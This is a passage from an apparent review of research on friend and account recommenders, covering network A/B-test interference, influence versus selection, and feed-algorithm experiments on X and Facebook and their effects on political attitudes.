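Sun and Taylor suggest that the display could make people's friendships more diverse and perhaps reduce homophily. It does help connect people who have no mutual friends, and such ties can reach new parts of the network, but it does this by drawing attention to similarities. If the app introduces Ana to more strangers from her hometown, fewer of her friends may know each other, but more of them may come from the same place.

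### Advertisements for health accounts

Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow Nudges without Budges*, tried to connect people on X to accounts they might not otherwise have considered. They used X's advertising system to reach American followers of five popular accounts that had spread health misinformation. For three days in February 2025, the advertisements recommended either the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or Those Nerdy Girls, a group of women scientists who explain health research.

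The researchers also varied the message. One version invited people to follow the account for health information. The other warned that social media can trap people in information bubbles and encouraged them to "break the bubble". The researchers meant this second version to appeal to people who value independence and like to do their own research.

| Advertisement | Views | Clicks | Click rate | New follows |
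|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC, neutral message | 6,806 | 64 | 0.94% | Unknown |
| CDC, persuasive message | 7,305 | 114 | 1.56% | Unknown |
| Those Nerdy Girls, neutral message | 7,075 | 59 | 0.83% | 2 |
| Those Nerdy Girls, persuasive message | 7,396 | 59 | 0.80% | 1 |

The persuasive advertisement for the CDC drew significantly more clicks than the others. Overall, only about one view in 100 led to a click, which is typical of advertising on X. The 28,582 views included repeat views by the same people, so fewer than 28,582 users took part.

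Kurek and colleagues could not count new followers directly because X had restricted researchers' access to its data. Those Nerdy Girls shared their list of followers, which showed that the two advertisements for them had gained three follows at about $164 each. The CDC declined to share its list. Its advertisements may have produced more follows, but probably not many, since they received only 178 clicks.

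In a follow-up survey of 400 X users who expressed some mistrust of vaccines or science, many of those who would not click said they rarely act on advertisements or found this one unappealing. Some distrusted the CDC, and others had never heard of Those Nerdy Girls.

The experiment tests a people recommender only indirectly. A recommender would select accounts that each user is likely to accept, and might show that a friend already follows them. These advertisements instead recommended accounts that the audience had reason to distrust or ignore. The results suggest that showing people a different kind of account will do little to change whom they follow if they don't want what it offers.

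### What the outcomes say about preferences

Friend suggestions changed networks on SocialBlue and Kwai, and they altered the mix of weak and strong ties in LinkedIn's experiments. On Twitter, which accounts were suggested had a clear effect only on users who accepted all the suggestions. The results from Kwai suggest that newcomers may be easier to influence. The established X users in the advertising experiment hardly responded, but the format and the accounts on offer could also explain that.

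The effects on users depended on the outcome measured. Suggestions made Kwai users more active, while suggestions from more varied circles had no detectable effect on Twitter users' activity. These findings are compatible, because people may enjoy more contacts without caring whether those contacts know each other. On LinkedIn, changing the mix of users' ties affected job moves, perhaps because one useful contact can be enough to get someone a job.

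None of the experiments measured preferences directly. In each case, users could have behaved as they did without any change in what they wanted.

| Experiment | Observed behaviour | Explanation that requires no change in preferences |
|---|---|---|
| IBM SocialBlue | Popular users gained disproportionately from friend-of-friend suggestions | They were friends of friends to more people, so the software suggested them more often |
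| Kwai | Users posted, watched and interacted more | They had a larger audience and more contacts to watch and answer |
| Twitter | Retention, posts and likes did not detectably differ | People's tastes stayed the same, or changed without affecting how active they were |
| LinkedIn | Weaker ties led to more applications and job moves | Users heard about more jobs that they already wanted |
| Shared traits | Viewers sent more friend requests | They already liked people with that trait and now knew who had it |
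| Health advertisements | Few people clicked or followed | They already disliked advertisements or distrusted the accounts |

The Twitter result is the easiest to misread, because the researchers measured users' activity rather than their interests. A user who followed people from three circles might have become interested in climbing, while one who followed only colleagues became interested in office politics. If both visited Twitter every day and liked ten posts, the researchers would have found no difference between them.

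A better test of preferences would offer both groups the same choices. After several months, for example, researchers could show everyone the same posts by strangers, some about climbing and some not, and compare what each group chose to read. They could also ask people directly about their preferences, as researchers asked about political attitudes in an experiment on X's feed.

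## Why a standard A/B test misjudges changes to a network

An A/B test is a randomised experiment in which the treatment group sees a new version of a product and the control group sees the old one. Comparing the two groups works only if a user's outcome depends on her own group and not on anyone else's. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption. If z lists everybody's group and zᵢ is user i's own group, it says that

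Yᵢ(z) = Yᵢ(zᵢ)

where Yᵢ is user i's outcome, such as her number of friends. Interference occurs when the assumption fails. The assumption is reasonable for a new font, but not for friend suggestions, because every tie has two ends.

Suppose Ana is in the treatment group and Chloe is in the control group. The new version suggests Chloe to Ana, and they become friends. Chloe now has one more friend, although she still sees the old version. Ana's colleagues are also now friends of Chloe's friend, so the old version starts suggesting them to Chloe. If she adds one of them, the test counts that friendship in favour of the old version.

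Suppose half the users of a large network get a new version of its friend recommender, which leads each of them to add two random people. A treated user gains those two friends, plus one more on average from other treated users who add her. A control user also gains one friend on average in this way, so the measured difference is two. But if everyone had the new version, each user would gain an average of four friends, two whom she added and two who added her. Companies usually want to know the global average treatment effect, which is the average outcome if everyone has the new version minus the average if nobody does, and here the test measures only half of it.

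Interference can also make a test overstate a benefit. If Chloe accepts only one friend request a week, requests from treated users may crowd out requests from control users, and the test will count the displaced friendships as a benefit. Karrer, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Network experimentation at scale*, describe a similar problem in a Facebook test that promoted job advertisements with few applicants. The ordinary test showed a 71.8 percent rise in applications to jobs with no previous applicants, compared with 49.7 percent when Facebook randomised whole commuting zones. In the ordinary test, treated users had applied to some of these jobs first, leaving fewer without applicants for the control group.

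### When friends influence each other

The error grows if new friends also change how users behave. Trencséni (2026), in *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, models a user's posts as a baseline plus a response to her friends' posts. If everyone has k friends, the average number of posts settles at

c = λ / (1 − νk)

where λ is the baseline and ν is the number of extra posts that each friend's post inspires. With a baseline of one post a day, 20 friends and ν = 0.025, everyone posts twice a day.

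Now suppose a recommender leads each user who has it to add one random friend. After a full launch, everyone has 22 friends and posts 2.22 times a day, an increase of 0.22. In a test on half of the users, treated users have 21.5 friends on average and control users have 20.5. That one-friend difference adds about 0.05 posts a day, so the test measures about a quarter of the launch effect.

In Trencséni's simulations of 100,000 users, tests measured a smaller share of the treatment's effect as the treatment added more friendships. He also simulated treatments that left the network unchanged, and found that running the tests longer did not make the results more accurate. The extra activity that spread between friends reached both groups and mostly cancelled out in the comparison. The size of the error depends on how strongly friends influence each other, which he assumed rather than measured.

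### Randomising clusters

One remedy is to assign whole clusters of connected people to the same version. Most of a treated user's contacts are then treated too, so her experience is closer to what it would be after a full launch.

Facebook saw the benefit of cluster testing when it tested a new way to reply to Stories, which are short-lived posts. Viewers with the new design sent 24 percent fewer emoji replies. The ordinary test detected no change in the number of these replies that authors received, because each author had viewers in both groups. The cluster test detected a 6.4 percent drop, still much less than 24 percent because only about 40 percent of the relevant ties lay within clusters.

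Larger clusters keep more ties inside them but leave fewer clusters to compare. In the job test, randomising commuting zones widened the margin of error from about 5 to 18 percentage points. Dense networks are also hard to divide. Saint-Jacques, Varshney and colleagues (2019), in *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn*, report that splitting LinkedIn into 10,000 equal clusters left the average member with about 80 percent of her connections outside her cluster.

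A further problem is that people recommenders can create ties between clusters after the test begins. In Trencséni's simulations, cluster tests captured most of the effect when the network had clear communities and the new friends were friends of friends. When the new friends were random users, cluster tests lost their advantage as the number of new friendships grew. A cluster test might therefore measure a friend-of-friend recommender fairly well but underestimate the effect of one that introduces strangers, such as beekeepers from different countries.

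### Randomising ego networks

LinkedIn uses ego networks to measure how a change made for one person's contacts affects that person, called the ego. If Ana is an ego, LinkedIn can give her contacts the new version while she keeps the old one. Any systematic difference between egos like Ana and egos whose contacts have the old version then comes from the contacts having the new version.

This design can change a company's decision. One LinkedIn feed algorithm reduced engagement by 5 percent among the people who had it, which would have counted against it in an ordinary test. But they also commented, liked and reshared 16 percent more, and engagement among the egos rose by 3.1 percent.

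The design needs many people because only the egos' outcomes count. Saint-Jacques and colleagues had to treat 10 million people to study about 200,000 egos. *Improving Ego-Cluster for Network Effect Measurement* (Su and Duan, 2023) describes a later version that produced about a million ego clusters and reduced spillover from contacts with ties to egos in the other group. However, the design still measures only the influence of direct contacts, not effects that travel further.

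It also relies on the network staying much the same. In 2019, LinkedIn advised never using clusters more than a month old. A people recommender is supposed to change the network, so the better it works, the faster the clusters go out of date.

### Randomising pairs

A company can also randomise each pair of users separately, as Sun and Taylor did in their experiment with shared traits. This method suits questions about which introductions people accept, and large networks contain a huge number of pairs. But each viewer sees a mixture of both versions, so if a shared hometown leads Ana to add one person instead of another, the test may record a gain even though her number of friends stays the same.

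The mixture also makes it hard to estimate what a full launch would do. If a coin toss decides which version each of a user's 200 connections gets, the share who get the new version will nearly always be between 43 and 57 percent. Researchers then have to extrapolate from users whose share is near 50 percent to a network where it is 0 or 100 percent.

*Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (Kuriksha and Hung, 2026), by two Meta researchers, proposes randomising users instead and assigning each tie to treatment or control based on the groups of the two people it connects. If they are in different groups, a fixed rule or a coin toss decides. Most treated users then have mostly treated ties, and the method is about as precise as an ordinary test. It suits a new calling feature between existing friends, but it assumes that the treatment does not change the network, so it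 does not cover friend suggestions.

### When the treatment changes who counts

*Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) notes that most research on interference makes the same assumption. If the assumption is false, a standard correction for interference can show an effect where there is none. Wang, Bakhitov and Coey, also at Meta, give the following example in *Experimentation on Endogenous Graphs* (2024).

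Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ben gets a new recommender, which would connect him to Ana, who posts five times a week either way. The correction compares people whose contacts are all treated with people whose contacts are all untreated, and doubles each person's post count because each result of the toss has a probability of one half. If Ben gets the recommender, Ana has a treated contact and adds ten posts to the estimate. If he does not, she has no contact in the experiment and adds nothing. The estimate therefore averages five extra posts a week, although the true effect is zero.

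Their solution uses ties from before the experiment, which the treatment cannot have created. But it requires that whether each tie exists depends only on the treatment of the person at one end. Friend suggestions can violate this condition, because Ana's new friendships change whom the system suggests to Chloe.

### Delayed and indirect effects

Zhang and colleagues avoided these problems by simulating the same network with and without suggestions. A real platform cannot do this because it has only one history. In their model, each newcomer meets up to 100 strangers, favouring those who resemble her, and then up to 100 friends of friends, each of whom she has a 5 percent chance of befriending. When the recommender is on, every account then receives a suggestion.

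The researchers compared two recommenders. One suggested a random friend of a friend, and the other favoured accounts with similar embeddings. If m is some property of the network, the total effect of the suggestions at time T is

total effect at T = m(network with suggestions at T) − m(network without suggestions at T)

The delayed effect is the change in the total effect after the suggestions stop:

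delayed effect = total effect at T − total effect when suggestions stopped

The indirect effect comes from second-hand ties, which newcomers form through recommended ties. The researchers measured the direct effect by comparing a run in which they blocked second-hand ties with the network without suggestions. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect.

The most surprising result was that friend-of-friend suggestions lowered inequality in the number of ties at first but raised it later, especially after the suggestions had stopped. The researchers measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every account has the same number of ties and approaches 1 when a few accounts have nearly all of them.

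In an invented example, five accounts in a larger network have 2, 4, 4, 4 and 6 ties. Suggestions give each of them ten more and then stop. Five new accounts later join and make four ties each, while the older accounts' totals stay the same.

| | Gini without suggestions | Gini with suggestions | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| When suggestions stop | 0.16 | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| After the newcomers join | 0.09 | 0.30 | +0.21 |

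Giving each original account ten extra ties makes those accounts more equal, because the gaps between them become small compared with their totals. But newcomers never receive the extra ties, so the older accounts become a well-connected minority. The delayed effect is 0.21 − (−0.11) = 0.32. When Zhang and colleagues made users drop an old tie for every suggestion they accepted, the delayed effect shrank, because suggestions no longer increased the older accounts' total ties.

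Friend-of-friend suggestions reduced homophily, as in the random triangles that Abebe and colleagues studied, while suggestions of similar accounts increased it. Both effects persisted after the suggestions stopped but faded over time.

These results all come from simulations, with only five runs for each setting. The model also leaves out friendships that existing users form with each other without the recommender. If it included them, newcomers might keep making friends after joining and catch up with older accounts, and the later rise in inequality could be smaller. Real platforms also rarely switch their recommenders off. The simulations show that an effect can change direction over time, but not that this has happened on Facebook or LinkedIn.

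The researchers also ran simulated A/B tests, in which they knew the true effect. Even after they adjusted for interference, the tests greatly underestimated how much friend-of-friend suggestions changed clustering, the extent to which a user's contacts are connected to each other. The tests also underestimated this recommender's effect on homophily and overestimated the other recommender's. In most settings, the estimates got worse over time. Real tests often last only a few weeks, so they may avoid some of this error, but they miss the delayed effects.

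### Choosing the comparison

A before-and-after comparison avoids splitting users into groups, but it treats every change in the network as an effect of the recommender. In the simulations, clustering fell as the network grew, even without suggestions, so the comparison roughly doubled the apparent effect of friend-of-friend suggestions. It gave the wrong sign for suggestions of similar accounts, because clustering fell while that recommender was running but would have fallen further without it.

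Suppose a network's clustering coefficient is 0.25 after a year with recommender A. Three comparisons, using invented figures for the alternatives, lead to different conclusions.

| Comparison network | Clustering | Conclusion about A |
|---|---|---|
| The same network a year earlier | 0.30 | Clustering fell by 0.05 while A was running |
| The network today if there had been no suggestions | 0.20 | A raised clustering by 0.05 |
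| The network today if it had used recommender B | 0.28 | A produced 0.03 less clustering than B |

All three conclusions are true, but they answer different questions. Comparing the network with its state a year earlier shows whether users' circles have become more tightly knit. Finding out whether the recommender is responsible requires a comparison with the network as it would be without suggestions. A company that will certainly keep some recommender needs the comparison with B.

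Confusing these questions can lead to bad decisions. A critic might blame A for raising clustering and persuade the company to adopt B, which would raise it even more. LinkedIn's experiments with weak ties compared versions of People You May Know with each other, so they can help the company choose a version but don't show how many people would have found jobs without the feature.

Without a list of suggested accounts, users might search for old classmates, follow people whose posts their friends share, or copy a published list of celebrities. Each of these would produce a different network. A claim that a recommender increases segregation or inequality therefore needs to specify what users would have done instead, and when the researchers measured the result.

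### Experiments without the platform's help

Outside researchers can't randomise People You May Know. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) reviews the alternatives. On closed platforms, researchers can use ordinary features such as advertisements and direct messages, or create automated accounts, as in the follow-back experiments with bots. Those experiments can measure how people respond to a particular stranger, but not how a recommender changes a network over several months.

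Researchers can also ask volunteers to install a browser extension that changes what they see on a website. An extension could hide friend suggestions from a random half of the volunteers, which would approximate the comparison with no suggestions. But the platform would still suggest the volunteers to other people, so they would receive some friend requests that the recommender had prompted.

Outside researchers can test more on open platforms such as Bluesky, which runs on a public protocol that lets outsiders build apps, recommendation systems and moderation services for the live network. Researchers have already used open platforms to test alternative feeds and an app designed to reduce emotional manipulation. They could also build an app with two versions of its follow suggestions, randomly assign each user to one version, and track the resulting ties for a year.

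Interference would still affect such an experiment. If 2,000 volunteers are scattered across a network of millions, few will have ties to each other, so the control group will stay almost unaffected. But the treated volunteers will miss any benefit of having treated friends, and this missing benefit accounts for nearly all of the error in Trencséni's model when few users are treated. Recruiting whole groups, such as climbing clubs, would capture more of the effect, but the researchers would need many clubs, and their results might not apply to people who don't belong to one.

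A platform could also help by releasing its records. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) show in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that researchers can estimate how predictions affect outcomes if the data include the predictions and the predictions were partly random. For friend suggestions, the platform would have to record whom it showed to each user and occasionally shuffle the list. But their method assumes that a prediction affects only the person it is about, and they leave spillovers between people to future work.

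## Evidence that changed ties change preferences

A platform can record that Ana and Chloe connected in March and both went climbing every week by September, but those records don't explain why. Chloe may have talked Ana into it, which is influence. Ana may have accepted Chloe's request because she already wanted to climb, which is selection. Or a climbing wall may have opened near both of their offices. The two women end up alike in every case, but the tie changed what Ana wanted only if Chloe influenced her.

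The difference affects what changing a recommender would do. If Chloe influenced Ana, suggesting fewer climbers would leave fewer people wanting to climb, but if Ana chose Chloe because of the climbing, the same change would alter Ana's contacts and not her tastes. The follow-back experiment with partisan bots showed that selection is strong in politics, so a one-party network need not result from persuasion.

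### Why observation rarely separates influence from selection

Shalizi and Thomas (2010) illustrate the problem in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* by asking whether Ian would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Ian might jump because Joey's example inspired him. But the two might also be friends because they both enjoy jumping off bridges, or because they met on roller coasters and share a taste for danger. Or they might both jump because they are on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940. Stopping Joey would help keep Ian on the bridge only if Ian would jump because of Joey's example.

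Researchers can allow for a trait they have recorded, such as membership of a thrill-seekers' club. Traits that nobody recorded cause the trouble, because they create a chain between the two friends' behaviour:

Joey's past behaviour ← Joey's trait → friendship ← Ian's trait → Ian's later behaviour

The arrows run from cause to effect. Joey's past jumps are evidence of his taste for danger. Since similar people become friends, his taste is also evidence of Ian's, which affects what Ian does next. Joey's behaviour therefore predicts Ian's even if neither influences the other.

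An invented example shows how large the illusion can be. Suppose that nobody in a network influences anybody else, and that half of the users are adventurous. In any year, 40 percent of adventurous people and 10 percent of the others go climbing, and 80 percent of each person's friends are the same type as that person.

| Chance of climbing this year | A given friend climbed last year | That friend did not |
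|---|---|---|
| All users | 30% | 23% |
| Users who did not climb last year | 28% | 20% |

A researcher who did not know which people were adventurous might conclude that climbing spreads between friends. Researchers often compare only people who had not climbed before, but this precaution does not remove the gap between those with climbing friends and those without.

Shalizi and Thomas prove that no statistical method can remove this ambiguity without strong assumptions or data on either the traits that affect the behaviour or the traits that led to the tie. One of the more careful studies they discuss matched users of an instant messaging service on 46 characteristics, but an unmeasured characteristic could still account for some of the influence it reported. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that such detailed records are expensive to collect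 and that existing network data rarely include them. A company that runs a people recommender has an unusual advantage because it knows what led the software to suggest Chloe, though it still doesn't know why Ana accepted.

One-way friendships can appear to show influence even when there is none. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, while a new fast-food restaurant would affect both. Researchers had used this reasoning to argue that obesity spreads between friends. But Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and found the same asymmetry. It can arise when the people named as friends differ systematically from those who name them. This condition is easy to meet on a service like X, where popular accounts have many followers who are quite unlike them.

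Larger datasets don't solve the problem either. In *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media*, Kozitsin and Proskurnikov (2026) examined more than 19,000 likes on 308 local news posts among about 290,000 VK users in one Siberian region. Users were more likely to like a post if friends of their friends had liked it, even when none of their own friends had. Friends of friends may have influenced them, but the researchers suspect that VK's software simply showed users posts that friends of friends had liked. They could not see users' feeds to check.

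### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Experiments avoid the problem by randomly varying what people see and then asking their views. Of these, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) best connects follows with attitudes. It ran in summer 2023, when X users could choose between two feeds. "Following" showed posts from followed accounts in chronological order. "For you" used an algorithm that reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts the user did not follow.

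The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, without X's involvement. They randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 6,043 people who began, 4,965 completed the final survey, and about 85 percent of those said they mostly or always kept to their assigned feed. Before the experiment, 76 percent had used the algorithmic feed, the default, and 24 percent the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments, one switching the algorithm on for some people and one switching it off for others.

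| At the end of the experiment | Chronological users who stayed | Chronological users switched to the algorithm | Algorithm users who stayed | Algorithm users switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
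| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on made people's views on policy and current events more conservative. An index combining all the questions on these subjects shifted by 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move a person from the middle of the group to roughly the 55th percentile. The change seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

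Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on attitudes or follows. A shortage of participants can't explain this, because about three times as many people had started on the algorithmic feed. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other one.

Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained 58 percent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 percent more from political activists. Conservative-leaning posts were 20 percent more common, and liberal-leaning posts were 3 percent more common.

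Some of the people who switched to it then followed the accounts it had shown them. The share who followed any conservative account rose by 3.7 percentage points (interval 0.5 to 7.0). The increase was clearest for conservative activists, and follows of liberal accounts did not change significantly.

To measure the effect of the new follows alone, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each participant's chronological feed. That feed contains only what followed accounts post or share, so the algorithm can affect it only by changing whom people follow. Among people who had switched the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher, a rise from about 15 to 24 percent. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

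This could explain why switching the algorithm off did nothing. Suppose Ben follows an activist the algorithm showed him in May. If he switches to the chronological feed in July, he will still see the activist's posts.

### What the follows explain

The experiment randomised which feed people saw, not whom they followed. People who switched the algorithm on were paid to keep using it until they had answered the final survey, and most said they did. Their views may have changed because of the posts from strangers, the accounts they newly followed or both. An experiment could separate the two causes by letting half of the participants see the algorithmic feed but preventing them from following anyone new. No one in this study switched the algorithm on and later off again, so the claim that its effects last comes from comparing two different groups of people.

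People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news than those using the algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found that switching the algorithm on had an effect and switching it off did not. But people who reject a default setting may also care more about control or react differently to unfamiliar posts, and the survey did not measure either. The table does support the researchers' explanation in one respect, because after seven weeks the people who switched the algorithm on had views close to those of people who had used it all along.

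The evidence about follows is also thinner than the evidence about attitudes. Only 2,387 participants let the researchers see whom they followed, and 556 of them had started on the chronological feed. The browser data at the end of the experiment came from 599 people.

The "For you" feed still resembles a people recommender because it introduces users to accounts they don't follow. But it does so with a post, while Who to Follow uses a name and a button. The experiment did not vary Who to Follow, and users who discover an account through an angry post may choose differently from users who see a list of accounts their friends follow. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid, one of several experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), noted that nobody knows whether the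 effect fades or grows over the long term, or how the algorithm affects people who are new to X. Account suggestions are likely to matter most to these newcomers.

### Meta's experiments in 2020

Before this study, the best-known experiment on feed algorithms had detected no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes, even though it changed what users saw. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of their usual ones for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 percent, according to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*,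 and uncivil posts fell by almost half. Posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds.

Gauthier and colleagues argue that Meta's findings agree with their own, because Meta's experiment only switched the algorithm off. Participants kept the friends, groups and pages they had gathered over the years, some of which the algorithm had probably led them to. A chronological feed draws on those same ties, so on this account the Meta study measured the effect of removing the ranking while leaving the network as it was.

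That explanation is plausible but untested on Facebook, where nobody has published the matching experiment of switching an algorithm on for people who have never had one. The Meta researchers suggested two other explanations: that three months may be too short, and that participants' friends still used the algorithmic feed, so its influence could reach participants through what their friends chose to share, which is another case of interference. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises a related concern, that algorithms may change what people write, which can't be undone by changing the feeds of a small group of readers.

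A second Meta experiment reduced posts from like-minded friends, groups and pages by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) reports no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarization and opinions of the candidates. Again, users kept their ties and only saw fewer posts from them. Much of the replacement content came from neither side, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of hearing less from allies than about the effect of hearing more from opponents.

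These null results rule out large effects over a few weeks, but not small effects that build up slowly. Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* calculates that changing Facebook's ranking for about six weeks altered affective polarization by less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a nationwide rise of 1.1 standard deviations. Small effects could in principle add up to a substantial part of that rise over many years, and the experiments were too small to test this. The Institute still sees other reasons to doubt that social media contributed that much.

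Feelings can also change quickly without any change in ties. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers altered how many hostile partisan posts 1,256 X users saw over ten days. This moved their feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Feelings may therefore depend as much on which posts people see from an account as on which accounts they follow.

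### Paying people to follow the other side

A more direct test is to choose accounts at random, get people to follow them, and then survey those people. The experiments that have done this used accounts of politicians, activists and news outlets rather than friends, so their results apply more to a product like Who to Follow than to People You May Know.

For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail, Argyle and colleagues surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random group $11 to follow a bot for a month, without saying what it would post. Every day, the bot retweeted 24 messages from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about its posts. About 65 percent of the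 Democrats and 57 percent of the Republicans accepted the offer.

The Republicans who received the offer, including those who declined it, moved an average of 0.12 points to the right on a seven-point scale of policy opinions, or 0.11 standard deviations. The estimate was 0.19 points for those who followed the bot for the whole month, and 0.60 points, or 0.59 standard deviations, for those who answered every question about the posts correctly. However, only 53 people did so, and the method in effect attributes the whole group's shift to them, so the 0.60 estimate is too high if less attentive followers also changed their minds.

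Democrats moved 0.02 points to the left, which is indistinguishable from zero.

A backfire effect occurs when people respond to an opposing message by moving further away from it. Bail and colleagues could not tell what caused this one. The Republicans may have argued against the posts in their heads, or reacted to seeing more politics of any kind. The bot also showed them more posts by women and members of ethnic minorities, and some may have reacted to that. The bot mostly retweeted prominent figures, who tend to be more extreme than ordinary voters, so a friend or colleague from the other party might have had a different effect. The final survey came soon after the month ended, so nobody knows how long the shift lasted.

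A people recommender would seldom create such ties. Participants followed a bot for money, and some might have ignored or unfollowed it without the payments.

### Subscribing to news outlets

Levy (2021) tested a gentler intervention, much more like a real suggestion, in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*. In early 2018, he recruited 37,494 American Facebook users and randomly offered some of them subscriptions to up to four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC, and others subscriptions to up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News. They could subscribe by pressing Facebook's standard "Like Page" button. He didn't pay anyone to subscribe, and he sent no reminders.

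About half of the people offered news outlets subscribed to at least one. People were more willing to accept outlets that shared their politics, but 48 percent of those offered outlets from the other side accepted at least one. Many then visited the outlets' websites. The offers shifted the slant of the news sites people visited by 14 percent of the usual gap between liberals and conservatives.

About two months later, 17,635 participants answered questions about politics. The slant of the outlets had no detectable effect on their opinions about issues and political figures. But people offered the other side's outlets were slightly less hostile towards the opposing party than people offered their own side's outlets. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations across everyone who got an offer, and 0.06 for people who subscribed because of it. For those subscribers, the gap between feelings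 towards the two parties shrank by 0.96 degrees on a 100-degree scale. In national surveys, the same gap grew by between 4 and 11 degrees from 1996 to 2016, depending on which respondents one counts.

Levy's results and those of Bail and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because the effects were on different outcomes. Bail and colleagues found a backfire effect on policy opinions, where Levy found no change in either direction. Levy found an improvement in feelings about the parties. The ties also differed. People may be less resistant to an outlet they agreed to hear from, whose posts appear now and then among family photographs, than to 24 retweets a day from an unknown account.

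Levy's data also give a rough estimate of how much of the correlation between exposure and polarization is due to influence. Among people who received no offer, those with a larger share of posts from the other side's outlets were less polarized. An increase of one standard deviation in that share went with 0.38 standard deviations less polarization. When Levy used only the differences in exposure created by his random offers, the figure was 0.13. Exposure therefore accounted for about a third of the correlation, or about a quarter with another measure of slant. The rest presumably reflects selection and other differences between people. The true share could be higher over longer periods, because his subscribers had only two months with their new outlets, while the correlation may reflect years of reading. Anyone modeling how ties and opinions change together faces the same uncertainty when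 choosing how strongly friends influence each other.

Creating a tie does not guarantee that people will see much of the account at the other end. Levy writes the number of posts that user i sees from outlet j as

Eᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ × Pᵢⱼ × Uᵢ

where S is 1 if the user subscribes and 0 if not, P is the share of her feed that Facebook gives to the outlet once she subscribes, and U is the total number of posts she sees. Suppose Ana subscribes to Fox News and MSNBC and sees 3,000 posts in a month. If Facebook fills 1 percent of her feed with one outlet and 0.5 percent with the other, she sees 30 posts from the first and 15 from the second, although the two ties are identical. In the experiment, Facebook did show people fewer posts from the opposing outlets they had subscribed to than from congenial ones. A people recommender that introduced users to different views could therefore lose part of its effect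 to the feed.

Levy estimates that each extra percentage point of posts from the other side narrows the gap in feelings by 0.12 degrees. Raising the share from its usual 17 percent to 50 percent would narrow the gap by about 4 degrees, assuming that each additional opposing post has the same effect and that people would keep reading balanced feeds.

### Unfollowing

Removing ties may have a larger effect than adding them. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* describes two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 participants, in which researchers paid X users to unfollow influencers known for extreme partisan posts. These users' feelings towards the opposing party were 23.5 percent better than a control group's, and the improvement lasted at least six months, the longest of any effect in the experiments described here.

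The 23.5 percent improvement is relative, so it isn't directly comparable with Levy's result, which is in degrees. If the control group rated the other party at 20 degrees out of 100, for example, the improvement would be just under 5 degrees. The participants had also agreed to give up these accounts for money, and people who would refuse might respond differently.

Still, a larger effect from unfollowing would make sense. A hyperpartisan influencer may post dozens of times a day, often about how bad the other side is, whereas a newly added newspaper has to compete with everything else in the feed. Unfollowing also has a lasting effect, since the posts stay away unless the user follows the account again. A people recommender could reverse the change by suggesting the influencer again because many of the user's remaining contacts follow the account.

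## Models in which ties and opinions change together

The experiments on X and Facebook lasted weeks or months, and their participants were scattered across networks of millions. To learn how a recommender shapes both friendships and opinions in the long run, a company would have to use different recommenders on separate networks and record every member's ties and views for years. No published experiment appears to have done this. The review *Consensus or conflict?* found fairly direct evidence about how recommenders affect what people see, but weaker evidence about feedback loops and attitudes.

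Researchers choose rules for how people change their ties and opinions, then simulate the same artificial network with and without a recommender. The recommender's simulated effect depends largely on which rules they choose.

### Two rules for changing opinions

The simplest rule, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, is that people adopt a weighted average of the opinions around them:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t), summed over person i and her contacts

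Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at time t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight she gives to person j's opinion. Her weights add up to 1. If all the people in a network are connected, directly or through others, and each gives some weight to her own view, they all end up agreeing.

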